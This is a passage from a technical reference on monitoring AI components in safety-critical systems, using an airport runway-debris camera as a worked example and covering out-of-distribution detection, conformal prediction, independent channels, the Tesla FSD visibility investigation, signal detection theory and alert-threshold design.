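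### Checking the input

Some monitors check only the component's input, to see whether it lies within the operating domain, the conditions for which the developers designed and tested the component. In Issue 2, EASA asks applicants to monitor both the range of the inputs and their distribution. This means checking each picture, for example for enough light, as well as the mix of pictures over time. Suppose the developers trained the component mostly on daytime pictures, and the airport then moves much of its traffic to the night. Every picture may still be within range, but the error rate could rise, because a component tends to do better on the kinds of input that were common in its training data.

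A range is easy to check if an instrument measures it, but much harder if it is specified in words such as "dry or wet asphalt, in adequate light, without snow". Adelard warns that automatically checking a picture against such a description may be infeasible with current technology. The designer can instead define a narrower domain that a light meter and a rain gauge can measure. Other options are to add floodlights and monitor that they work, or to raise the contrast of dark pictures before the component receives them. The most cautious choice would be to accept only inputs that the developers have already tested, but this would lose the main benefit of a learned component, its ability to handle new pictures.

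An alternative, called out-of-distribution detection, is to use the training data to define what counts as normal. In one common version, the monitor uses the component's internal values. A neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers before it produces a label. The developers store these lists for the training pictures, and the monitor measures how far the list for a new picture lies from the nearest stored ones. If the training data contained no snow, the list for a picture of a snow-covered runway will probably lie far from all of them, and the monitor can raise an alert.

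This method fails to detect the error with the tyre strip on wet asphalt. The component classifies the strip as a shadow because its internal numbers for the picture resemble those for shadows, so a monitor that uses the same numbers will find thousands of close neighbours and raise no alert. The monitor may also raise false alerts, for example when an airliner in unfamiliar colours stands at the edge of a picture that the component classifies correctly.

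Adelard adds that every such method assumes the training data match the inputs the system will receive in operation, and that better detection can sometimes reduce the component's accuracy. It concludes that designers should not currently rely heavily on these monitors, and should use the hazard analysis to explore what happens when a monitor misses an unfamiliar input.

### Estimating uncertainty

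An image classifier usually attaches a number to each possible label, such as 0.97 for "clear" and 0.03 for "debris". The obvious monitor raises an alert when the highest number is too low. EASA wants the system to indicate confidence in the component's output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty, and to monitor whether that confidence stays at the specified level.

Adelard trusts these confidence values less. It lists several ways to produce them: training the component to output a confidence value alongside its answer, using the strength of the output signal, or testing whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. In almost all cases, the value comes from the component or depends on its outputs, so it shares the component's weaknesses. Adelard says nobody should read it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it.

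The two positions are compatible, since a designer can calculate a confidence value without assuming it is accurate. The designer can test it directly by collecting 1,000 pictures for which the component reported a confidence of about 0.97 and counting how many answers were right. If about 970 were right, the confidence value matches the component's accuracy, at least for that mix of pictures. The test has to be repeated for night, rain and each kind of debris, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another when the groups are counted together.

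**Ensembles** replace the single model with several, trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If five models give "debris" probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.61 and 0.04, the average is about 0.14, which looks fairly safe. But one model disagrees sharply with the rest, and the monitor can raise an alert when that happens. Models tend to agree where the training data left little room for different answers and to disagree where the data were sparse. They can also agree on a wrong answer. If nearly every dark strip in the training pictures was a shadow, all five may classify the tyre as a shadow. Five models also need roughly five times the computing of one.

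**Conformal prediction** is a statistical method that turns the component's numbers into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. The designer needs *n* pictures that played no part in training and whose true labels are known. For each of them, the designer calculates a score,

*s* = 1 − (the probability that the component gave to the true label),

so that a high score means the component gave the truth little weight. The designer then chooses *α*, the share of misses to tolerate, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes as the cut-off *q* the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In operation, the monitor puts a label into the set if 1 minus its probability is no higher than *q*. The guarantee is

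P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − *α*.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other *n*, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lies at or below the cut-off is therefore at least 1 − *α*, regardless of how the component works or how good it is.

For the runway, an *α* of 1 in 1,000 would add nothing, because the component's own answers are already right that often. Suppose the designer chooses 1 in 10,000 and has 99,999 labelled pictures. The cut-off is then the tenth-highest score. Say that it is 0.97, so a label enters the set whenever the component gives it a probability of at least 0.03. If both labels enter the set, the monitor raises an alert. On average, it will miss at most one error in 10,000 checks, which is one of the month's ten. (All of these numbers are invented, apart from the rank, which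 follows from the formula.)

This guarantee does not solve the whole problem, because it does not limit false alerts. A poor component will produce both labels for a large share of the pictures it gets right.

The guarantee is also an average over all checks. If debris lies on the runway in fewer than 1 of 10,000 checks, a set that always contains only "clear" satisfies the guarantee and misses every piece of debris. The designer can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off from pictures with debris. Guaranteeing no more than 1 miss in 100 pieces takes at least 99 such pictures, and guaranteeing no more than 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999. An airport may have trouble finding that many real examples.

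It is just as important that the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. After the airport resurfaces the runway or replaces a camera, the old pictures no longer represent the new ones, and the guarantee no longer holds, though nothing on the screen changes.

### Comparing with an independent source

A monitor can also compare the component's answer with evidence from a separate channel, such as a debris radar. How well that channel performs in the cases where the component is wrong matters more than its overall accuracy.

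Suppose the radar misses 5% of objects, whatever the camera component reports. It will then reveal 95 of every 100 wrong "clear" reports. A second camera network that is wrong in only 1 of 1,000 checks is far more accurate overall. But if it repeats the first network's mistake in 60 of those 100 cases, because both learned from the same pictures, it will reveal only 40. These figures are also invented. A designer should ask the supplier for the real ones, because the second channel's overall accuracy does not show how often it repeats the first channel's mistakes.

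Besides training data, two channels may share a power supply, a view of the runway, or the team of annotators who labelled their data. Heavy rain may degrade both a camera and a radar, though not necessarily to the same extent or on the same occasions.

A disagreement also does not show which channel is wrong. This may not matter much for the runway, because the operator can keep it closed until somebody has checked it. A system with no such safe default would need a third channel or some other reason to prefer one of the two.

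### Checking against physical limits and earlier outputs

Some answers cannot be right whatever the picture shows. A three-metre tyre fragment does not weigh two tonnes, and an object on the runway does not have coordinates in the car park. Other answers are possible on their own but do not fit what came before. If the component reports debris at 10:02 and "clear" at 10:05, and no vehicle has entered the runway, then one of the reports is probably wrong. (Wind or the blast from a jet engine might have moved the object, so the rule is not watertight.)

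These checks need only conventional software, which an assessor can examine line by line. They suit learned components because, as Adelard notes, the output of such components may swing back and forth or appear inconsistent when the input is almost constant. EASA similarly asks that the system monitor whether the component's outputs stay within specified performance boundaries.

How much the checks can catch depends on the component's output. They can test a height or a speed against many constraints, but a report of "clear" against almost none, because a runway could be clear at any time. They also miss an error that stays the same over time. If the component classifies the tyre as a shadow at 10:02, 10:05 and 10:08, its reports are consistent with one another.

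### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground using reflected radio waves. At about 1,950 feet, the left one read −8 feet. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, used the left altimeter's reading, so it switched to the mode intended for the last moments before touchdown and reduced thrust to idle.

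The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, so it kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the aircraft slowed. For a while, idle thrust looked normal to the crew because the aircraft had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose speed. The captain's display showed the false height and a mode label showed "RETARD", but no alert told the pilots that the two altimeters disagreed or that the autothrottle was using the faulty one. The stall warning sounded when the aircraft was below 500 feet. It crashed short of the runway, and nine people died. The Dutch Safety Board investigated the accident.

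This was a sensor failure in conventional automation, with no learned component. But the autothrottle's input resembled an AI error, because the altimeter did not mark its reading as invalid and the autothrottle then worked as designed for an aircraft about to touch down. A self-test of the autothrottle would have found no fault.

Two of the methods above would have worked. The altimeters differed by nearly 2,000 feet, and the ordinary barometric altimeters also contradicted the left one. The aircraft had an independent channel but no comparison that would stop the autothrottle from using the bad value and alert the crew to the reason. The same could happen at the runway if the airport bought a debris radar and put its picture on a separate screen, leaving the operator to notice when the two disagreed.

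The autopilot held the descent path, which removed the symptom the crew would have been most likely to notice, an aircraft sinking below that path. Automation that works well in one part of a system can hide an error in another part until little time is left.

### Checking a language assistant

A language assistant produces sentences, which a range check can do little to check for errors. Suppose the airport adds an assistant that answers questions from the day's notices. The operator asks when the runway lights will be back in service, and the assistant answers "at 16:00". A second language model can compare the answer with the notices and label each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Adelard expects that some AI components may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor them effectively, perhaps one that is simpler or easier to explain.

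Checking the AI component's answer against the source notices should catch an invented time, since no notice contains it. The check will not catch an error in a notice itself. It may also miss an omission, such as an answer that leaves out a later notice extending a closure, unless the designer designs the check to look for missing information too.

Mistakes that both models make are harder to detect. Aviation notices normally give times in UTC, and in summer Paris is two hours ahead. If both models treat 16:00 as local time, the checker will confirm a wrong answer. A checker from another developer may share fewer mistakes with the first model, but the two may still have learned from much of the same text. A short conventional program that extracts and converts the time would be more reliable for that part of the answer. It makes sense to have such programs check everything they can, including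 runway numbers, dates and units, and leave the rest to the second model.

The designer can also ask the assistant the same question ten times and compare the answers. Invented details often vary from one attempt to the next, so disagreement is a useful warning. This check would miss a consistent error, such as misreading the time zone the same way all ten times.

Adelard points out that different kinds of AI component fail in different ways. A language model invents content, whereas a classifier can be systematically biased towards a wrong answer because it relies on the wrong features of the input. A monitor that works well for one may be of little use for the other.

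### Why confident errors on ordinary inputs are the hardest to detect

Most detection methods look for something unusual, such as a strange input, a low confidence value, a disagreement between models or a sudden change. Unusual inputs are riskier, but they are also rarer, so most errors can still occur on ordinary ones. Suppose a component processes 9,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 unusual ones in a month, and is wrong on 1 in 1,500 of the ordinary pictures and 1 in 250 of the unusual ones. The unusual pictures are six times as risky but account for only 4 of the 10 errors. A monitor that flagged every unusual picture would raise 1,000 alerts and miss the other 6 errors.

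A component can be highly confident in a wrong answer without malfunctioning. If 99 of 100 dark strips on wet asphalt are shadows, then 0.99 is the correct confidence for "clear", and the component will be wrong with that same confidence in the remaining case. Adelard describes the general problem in medical terms. Operators or monitors diagnose an AI component's "pathology" from its symptoms, but some pathologies produce no distinguishable symptom. Adelard's example is a wrong but highly plausible answer.

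A monitor can find an error from the same picture the component used only if that picture contains the necessary information. If the tyre has a slightly sharper edge than a shadow and the component ignores it, a different model, or a person who looks closely, could find the error. But if the tyre and the shadow produce the same pixels, no monitor that works from that picture alone can tell them apart. The system then needs other evidence, such as a radar return, a camera view from another angle, a picture from before the strip fell, or a report from a driver on the runway.

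A monitor trained to recognise the component's errors needs examples of them, and a component that is wrong in 1 of 1,000 pictures yields only about 100 errors from 100,000 labelled pictures. If the developers take those pictures from the component's own training data, there will probably be even fewer errors, because the component has already learned the right answers. If an annotator labelled tyre strips as shadows, both the component and the monitor will learn that "clear" is correct there. For much the same reason, Adelard concludes that a monitor driven by the training data inherits many of the difficulties of assuring the component itself.

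The money for a second channel is therefore probably best spent on catching the errors that do the most harm and are hardest to detect. On the runway, that means a wrong "clear" report, because the driver usually discovers a wrong "debris" report within minutes, on arrival.

### Where the monitor sits in the system

EASA's HF-30 applies only once the system has detected an error. The three objectives on monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence are in a separate chapter of Issue 2, on explainability, and EASA also wants the system to record the monitoring results. An applicant who meets these objectives will at least have something to report to the end user, but none of them requires the system to determine whether a particular answer is right.

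Two further objectives govern safety risk mitigation, EASA's extra layer of protection for gaps in explainability and learning assurance. Under SRM-01, the applicant first plans all the other work and then decides whether the system needs this layer. The need grows with the AI level and how critical the component's function is. Relevant experience in service also affects the decision. An applicant cannot use the layer to make up for a weak safety assessment or poor information security.

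Under SRM-02, the applicant should then put the mitigation in place. In EASA's suggested architecture, a monitor that finds a problem in the output "passivates" the AI-based system, meaning that the system's outputs no longer have an effect, and the traditional backup takes over. EASA also suggests that the end user could have a switch to turn off the AI function, so that wrong outputs aren't a distraction. The safety assessment has to cover the monitor and the backup, and may require them to be independent of the AI component.

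For the runway system, the arrangement could work as follows.

1. The camera component reports "clear".
2. Separate software compares the report with the radar and with the previous pictures.
3. If they agree, the screen shows "clear".
4. If they disagree, the software withholds the report and the screen shows that the runway's condition is unknown.
5. The operator keeps the runway closed to the next aircraft and sends a driver to inspect it.

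The fallback here is the driver, who is slow to take over. Adelard doubts that a conventional backup system will often be available, because people tend to use AI for tasks that conventional software does badly. It expects most handovers to go to a person, who needs time and needs to know that something is wrong. This weakens EASA's suggested architecture where it would be most useful. The off-switch has the same limitation.

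Adelard's architecture has three kinds of monitor. Environment monitors check the inputs and the operating conditions, health monitors check the component's internal state, including its confidence, and behaviour monitors check the outputs against limits known to be safe. One mechanism can do more than one of these jobs. Adelard's example is geofencing, which keeps an autonomous vehicle inside a permitted area and so limits both its behaviour and its environment.

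Adelard defines three regions to decide when a monitor should step in. The operational envelope covers the conditions of normal use. The safe region, which the designer derives from the hazard analysis, covers the conditions in which the system remains safe. The effective region covers the conditions in which the system does its job, as shown by the supplier's specifications and tests. The operational envelope should lie inside both other regions.

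Effectiveness and safety do not always coincide. In thick fog the runway component may be useless, but this creates no hazard if the airport has stopped all movements. During a very busy hour it may classify every picture correctly but deliver its report after the next aircraft has started to roll, which makes it effective but unsafe. If conditions drift out of the envelope but stay inside both the effective and safe regions, the system may recover without help. If they leave either region, the monitor should intervene.

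Adelard admits that the neat boundaries are an idealisation. A learned component can fail at isolated points well inside the region where it has tested well, so a monitor that checks only whether the system is inside its boundaries will never flag the tyre strip. Tighter limits on what the component may do make it easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using it.

Adelard's assessment is qualitative and gives no detection rates for any of these monitors. A designer comparing suppliers will need each monitor's detection rate (the share of errors it flags) and false-alert rate (the share of correct outputs it flags). Both are necessary because a monitor that always raises an alert detects every error. Both rates also depend on the threshold and the test pictures, so a rate measured on sunny days at another airport may not carry over. Setting the threshold is a separate decision that depends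 on how false alerts affect the operator.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a monitor that depends on the same sensors as the component it watches. FSD steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it detects the road ahead with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is impaired, by glare or dust for example, and warn the driver.

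The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether it does so. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and extended it from about 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives NHTSA's reasons. By then the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

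In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each of these FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is consistent with a single cause, such as low sun, making both the component and its monitor fail, though NHTSA has not published a technical explanation.

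Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

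NHTSA followed up on 2 July with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter that reads in places like a checklist for assessing any monitor. It asks Tesla for the following, among much else:

- the number of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the visibility detector, from which one can calculate the detection and false-alert rates;
- the size of the data sets used to train and test them, and how many examples include fog, glare or airborne dust;
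- the time from the moment an obstruction comes into view to its recognition by the system, and from there to the alert and to disengagement;
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all;
- any trade-offs that Tesla observed when it changed the software to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking.

The counts may be hard to produce. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Any operator of a monitor can have this problem, because service records include false alerts but omit missed errors unless somebody finds them by other means. A detection rate calculated from those records alone will therefore tend to be too high.

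In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests an argument for radar as an independent channel, but the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes also indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. NHTSA wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Some of these crashes may belong in the box of the earlier table where the monitor detects the problem and the operator does not.

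Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false detections. The investigation has not ended. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), an article about a crash on 13 October, still described it as an engineering analysis. NHTSA has so far stated concerns and an alleged defect, but has not concluded that the monitor is defective.

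## Choosing when to alert

Most monitors produce a score, such as the spread among five models' outputs or the difference between a camera's reading and a radar's. A higher score means the AI component is more likely to be wrong. The designer sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alert whenever the score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more errors but interrupts the operator more often. NHTSA was partly asking about such a threshold when it asked Tesla about the trade-offs of reducing false detections.

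### Signal detection theory

Psychologists and engineers describe the trade-off with signal detection theory. Here the "signal" is an error by the AI component, and each check for an error has one of four outcomes.

| | The AI component is wrong | The AI component is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor raises an alert** | Hit | False alert |
| **The monitor stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

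The theory's name for the monitor's detection rate is the hit rate, written *H*, and *F* stands for the false-alert rate.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of correct outputs form a bell curve, and that the scores of errors form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the monitor's sensitivity, *d′*. A monitor with a *d′* of 0 does no better than chance. One can calculate *d′* from the two rates:

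*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it.

Suppose the monitor for the invented runway system catches 95% of errors and flags 1% of correct outputs. Its sensitivity, *d′*, is then 1.64 − (−2.33), or about 3.97. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together and leaves *d′* unchanged. To catch more errors without more false alerts, the airport would need a monitor with better evidence.

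Signal detection theory treats every output as either right or wrong, but a report that the runway is clear is hard to classify if there is a pebble on it. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) combines the theory with fuzzy logic, in which an event can belong to a category to some degree. A simpler solution for the runway is to set the minimum size of object that counts as debris before counting errors.

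### Alert precision

Operators don't see hit rates. They see alerts, and need to know how many of them are true. This share is the alert precision, and it depends on *p*, the share of outputs that are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

alert precision = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

For the runway system, *p* is 0.001. The monitor catches 9.5 of the 10 errors in an average month. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 correct outputs, which adds about 100 false alerts. The operator therefore receives about 109 alerts a month, and fewer than 9% of them are true.

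Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* works through nearly the same numbers for a medical test. If 1 person in 1,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with few false alerts per opportunity will mostly warn drivers of collisions that were not going to happen.

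A stricter threshold improves precision. If the designer lowers the false-alert rate to 0.08% and *d′* stays at 3.97, the bell curves give a hit rate of about 79%. The table also includes a threshold between the two.

| Threshold | False-alert rate | Hit rate | True alerts a month | False alerts a month | Missed errors a month | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
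| Middle | 0.35% | 90% | 9.0 | 35 | 1.0 | 21% |
| Strict | 0.08% | 79% | 7.9 | 8 | 2.1 | 50% |

With the strict threshold, half of the alerts are true, but the monitor misses about 2 errors in 10.

These figures depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the model. The errors may not even form a single curve. Suppose 2 of the 10 errors are confident mistakes on ordinary pictures, with scores distributed like those of correct outputs. To reach a hit rate of 95%, the monitor would have to catch the other 8 errors and about three quarters of these confident mistakes. It would then also flag about three quarters of all correct outputs, or some 7,500 a month. A designer should therefore measure the hit rate at each candidate threshold rather than calculate it from a single measured point.

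### Weighing a miss against a false alert

Let *C*ₘ be the cost of a missed error and *C*ᶠ the cost of a false alert. If one leaves out the cost of responding to true alerts, the monthly cost is

(missed errors × *C*ₘ) + (false alerts × *C*ᶠ).

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one prevents about 1.6 missed errors and adds about 92 false alerts. The loose threshold is therefore better if a missed error is more than about 58 times as harmful as a false alert.

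Usually neither will be the best choice. The theory gives a rule for the cheapest threshold, which is to raise an alert when

*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*C*ᶠ / *C*ₘ).

*L* is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a score is among errors than among correct outputs. It is about 3.9 at the loose threshold, which is ideal only if a miss is about 258 times as harmful as a false alert. It is about 104 at the strict threshold, which is ideal if a miss is about 10 times as harmful. If a miss is 58 times as harmful, the loose and strict thresholds each result in harm equivalent to 129 false alerts a month, compared with 94 for the middle threshold.

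A false alert closes the runway for a few minutes and sends a driver out. Missing a wrong "clear" is far more serious than missing a wrong "debris", so it makes sense to set a loose alert threshold for "clear" reports and a strict one for "debris" reports, or to have no alert for "debris" reports. The threshold could also change with the traffic, since a short closure is much less disruptive at three in the morning than at the busiest hour, but the operator would then have to keep track of another mode.

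The calculation assumes that the hundredth false alert does as much harm as the first. This would be wrong if false alerts lead the operator to ignore true ones.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an alerting system can affect its operator. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines reliance as the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert sounds. A perfectly rational operator would base compliance on how often alerts are correct and reliance on how often silence is correct.

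For the runway, the monitor is nearly always right when it stays silent. The component has erred in about 1 in 20,000 silent checks with the loose threshold, and in about 1 in 4,800 with the strict one. An operator would have good reason to rely on silence with either threshold, but much less reason to act on an alert with the loose one.

If the two tendencies were independent, false alerts would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who had two tasks of equal priority. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

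One group worked without help. For the other three, a synthesised voice announced that the gauge was out of range. The voice was always right for one group. For another, it announced all 40 failures but also gave false alerts in 32 of the 40 normal trials. For the last group, it gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

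| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alerts | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Mean response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Mean response time after a true alert | no alerts | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The students whose aid gave false alerts still accepted 93% of true alerts, along with 35% of false ones. But they took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as the group with a perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students checked the gauge first.

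Their joystick work also suffered before any alert sounded. These students could have ignored the gauge until the voice alert sounded, because their aid never missed a failure. They evidently watched it anyway, so false alerts had reduced their reliance on the aid as well as their compliance with its alerts. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) had already reported signs of this in an eye-tracking study of people flying a simulated drone. Frequent false alerts drew their attention towards the system gauges and away from other tasks. This may be because people notice false alerts more easily than misses and conclude that the aid is generally unreliable.

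Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alerts at once, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alerts do more damage overall, although the difference between the two groups in the joystick task was not statistically significant. Other laboratory studies have found that misses can also reduce compliance, though by less.

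The ranking of misses and false alerts may not carry over to a control room. The students expected misses, faced a failure in every second trial and learned after each trial whether they had been right. A runway operator with the strict monitor gets no such feedback and faces only about two missed errors among nearly 10,000 silent checks, so is unlikely to catch 95% of them. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes. The experiment is stronger evidence that false alerts slow people down than that rare misses are harmless.

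### Do false alerts make professionals ignore true ones?

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) link low alert precision to operators responding slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The best-known evidence against it comes from people at work.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic control facilities. A conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. The researchers determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took and whether the aircraft lost the required separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that went unanswered or were answered late, nor did they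 have more losses of separation.

This is good evidence against a general rule that false alerts make people stop responding. But five facilities are a small sample for comparing rates, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic themselves, so a conflict alert often confirms what they already know. An operator whose only information about the runway is the AI component's "clear" has much less information for judging an alert.

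False alerts can be far more common than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. The estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so we cannot tell from it whether they also ignored warnings that mattered. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which experts classified 313 as false. The causes included a misalignment in how the system combined position data from different sensors, which the system's operator should repair before anyone adjusts a threshold.

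The formula from the beginning of this reference shows how strong the cry-wolf effect would have to be to change the design. The share of detected errors that the operator takes in from the alert is *a*. The share of the remaining errors that the operator finds unaided is *u*, which was 0.1. If *a* is 0.9 with the strict threshold, the operator misses about 2.7 errors a month. The operator misses fewer with the loose threshold as long as *a* stays above about 0.77 there.

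The students accepted 93% of true alerts when 56% of alerts were true, and the controllers responded normally when 53% were true. Neither result shows how people respond when only 9% are true. A designer who prefers the loose threshold should measure this in a simulator, with false alerts as frequent as they will be in service.

### A minimum level of reliability

In a 2007 literature synthesis, Wickens and Dixon proposed that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite the same work for a threshold of about 75%, which they equate with a *d′* of 1.35. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even if they would do better to ignore it.

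The gauge experiment is broadly consistent with this. Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, and the two groups who used them did worse on average than the unaided students. The fit is closer for false alerts than for misses. The group whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group in detection or response time, so the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors.

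A target of 75% correct judgements is little use for rare errors, because the share of correct judgements depends on how often errors occur. A *d′* of 1.35 gives 75% when half of the cases contain a signal and the threshold is neutral, which is close to laboratory conditions. In the runway example, a monitor that never raises an alert would be right in 99.9% of checks, and so would the monitor with the strict threshold, which catches 79% of errors. A supplier could therefore advertise a monitor as "99.9% reliable" even if it detected no errors.

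Exceeding the level does not guarantee that people will benefit, either. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people had help from an aid with a *d′* of 3, which would be right about 93% of the time in a balanced test. Their performance was close to the predictions of the least efficient models of how a team combines two opinions, and substantially worse than that of pairs of people working together. The researchers attribute this to disuse, meaning that people gave too little weight to advice that was usually good.

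### Graded alerts

A designer can use more than one threshold. A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, has several levels that indicate how likely an error is. The runway monitor could use both the strict and loose thresholds.

| Alert | True alerts a month | False alerts a month | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Error likely" (score above the strict threshold) | 7.9 | 8 | 50% |
| "Error possible" (score between the two thresholds) | 1.6 | 92 | 1.7% |

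The grades contain the same 109 alerts as the loose threshold, but the operator now knows which 16 deserve the most attention. The lower grade looks poor, with about 58 false alerts for each true one. It is worth having only if the operator can respond to it cheaply. For "error likely", the operator might close the runway and send a driver. For "error possible", the operator might first spend 20 seconds looking at the picture, which would take about half an hour a month in total. (This helps only with errors that a person can see in the picture.)

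According to earlier research summarised by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, three-stage systems can reduce the problems of ordinary two-state alarms, because information about likelihood can guide operators' behaviour and improve their decisions. The argument for adding more stages, according to Balaud and Manzey (2015), is that each one gives more specific information.

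This may help less than it should. People made poor use of the aid with a *d′* of 3 even though its output included a certainty estimate. People also tend to respond to alerts in proportion to their stated likelihood, acting on about half of those that are 50% likely to be true. A runway operator who did this would dismiss half of the "error likely" alerts and so miss about 4 real errors a month. It would be safer to set one response for each grade and require the operator to carry it out every time.

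More grades also make the stated likelihoods harder to verify. Ten errors a month, spread evenly across five grades, would give about two per grade, so the airport would need years of records to check whether "20% likely" means 20%.

A graded system may also look good only because its designer compared it with a badly chosen two-state one. Much of the benefit in the runway table comes from the strict threshold, which a two-state alert could also use. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) makes a more useful comparison, testing three-stage and four-stage alarms against both a loose and a strict two-state alarm. A designer can ask a supplier for results from a similar trial.

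The designer can make each alert easier to check instead of adding grades. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) treat access to information about an alarm's validity as another remedy for the cry-wolf problem. For the runway, the display could show the camera picture beside the radar return.

Alerts can also be graded by urgency. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an early collision warning gives the driver more time but is more often unnecessary, because the hazard may disappear by itself. An early caution followed by an urgent warning eases this trade-off, but drivers may watch threats that never develop and notice an imminent one late.

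### How many alerts an operator can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have long had to limit the number of alarms one person receives. Their main references are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the figures from these documents.

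| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for about a day | Fewer than 5 (EEMUA: fewer than 10) | More than 20 |
| Distribution of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

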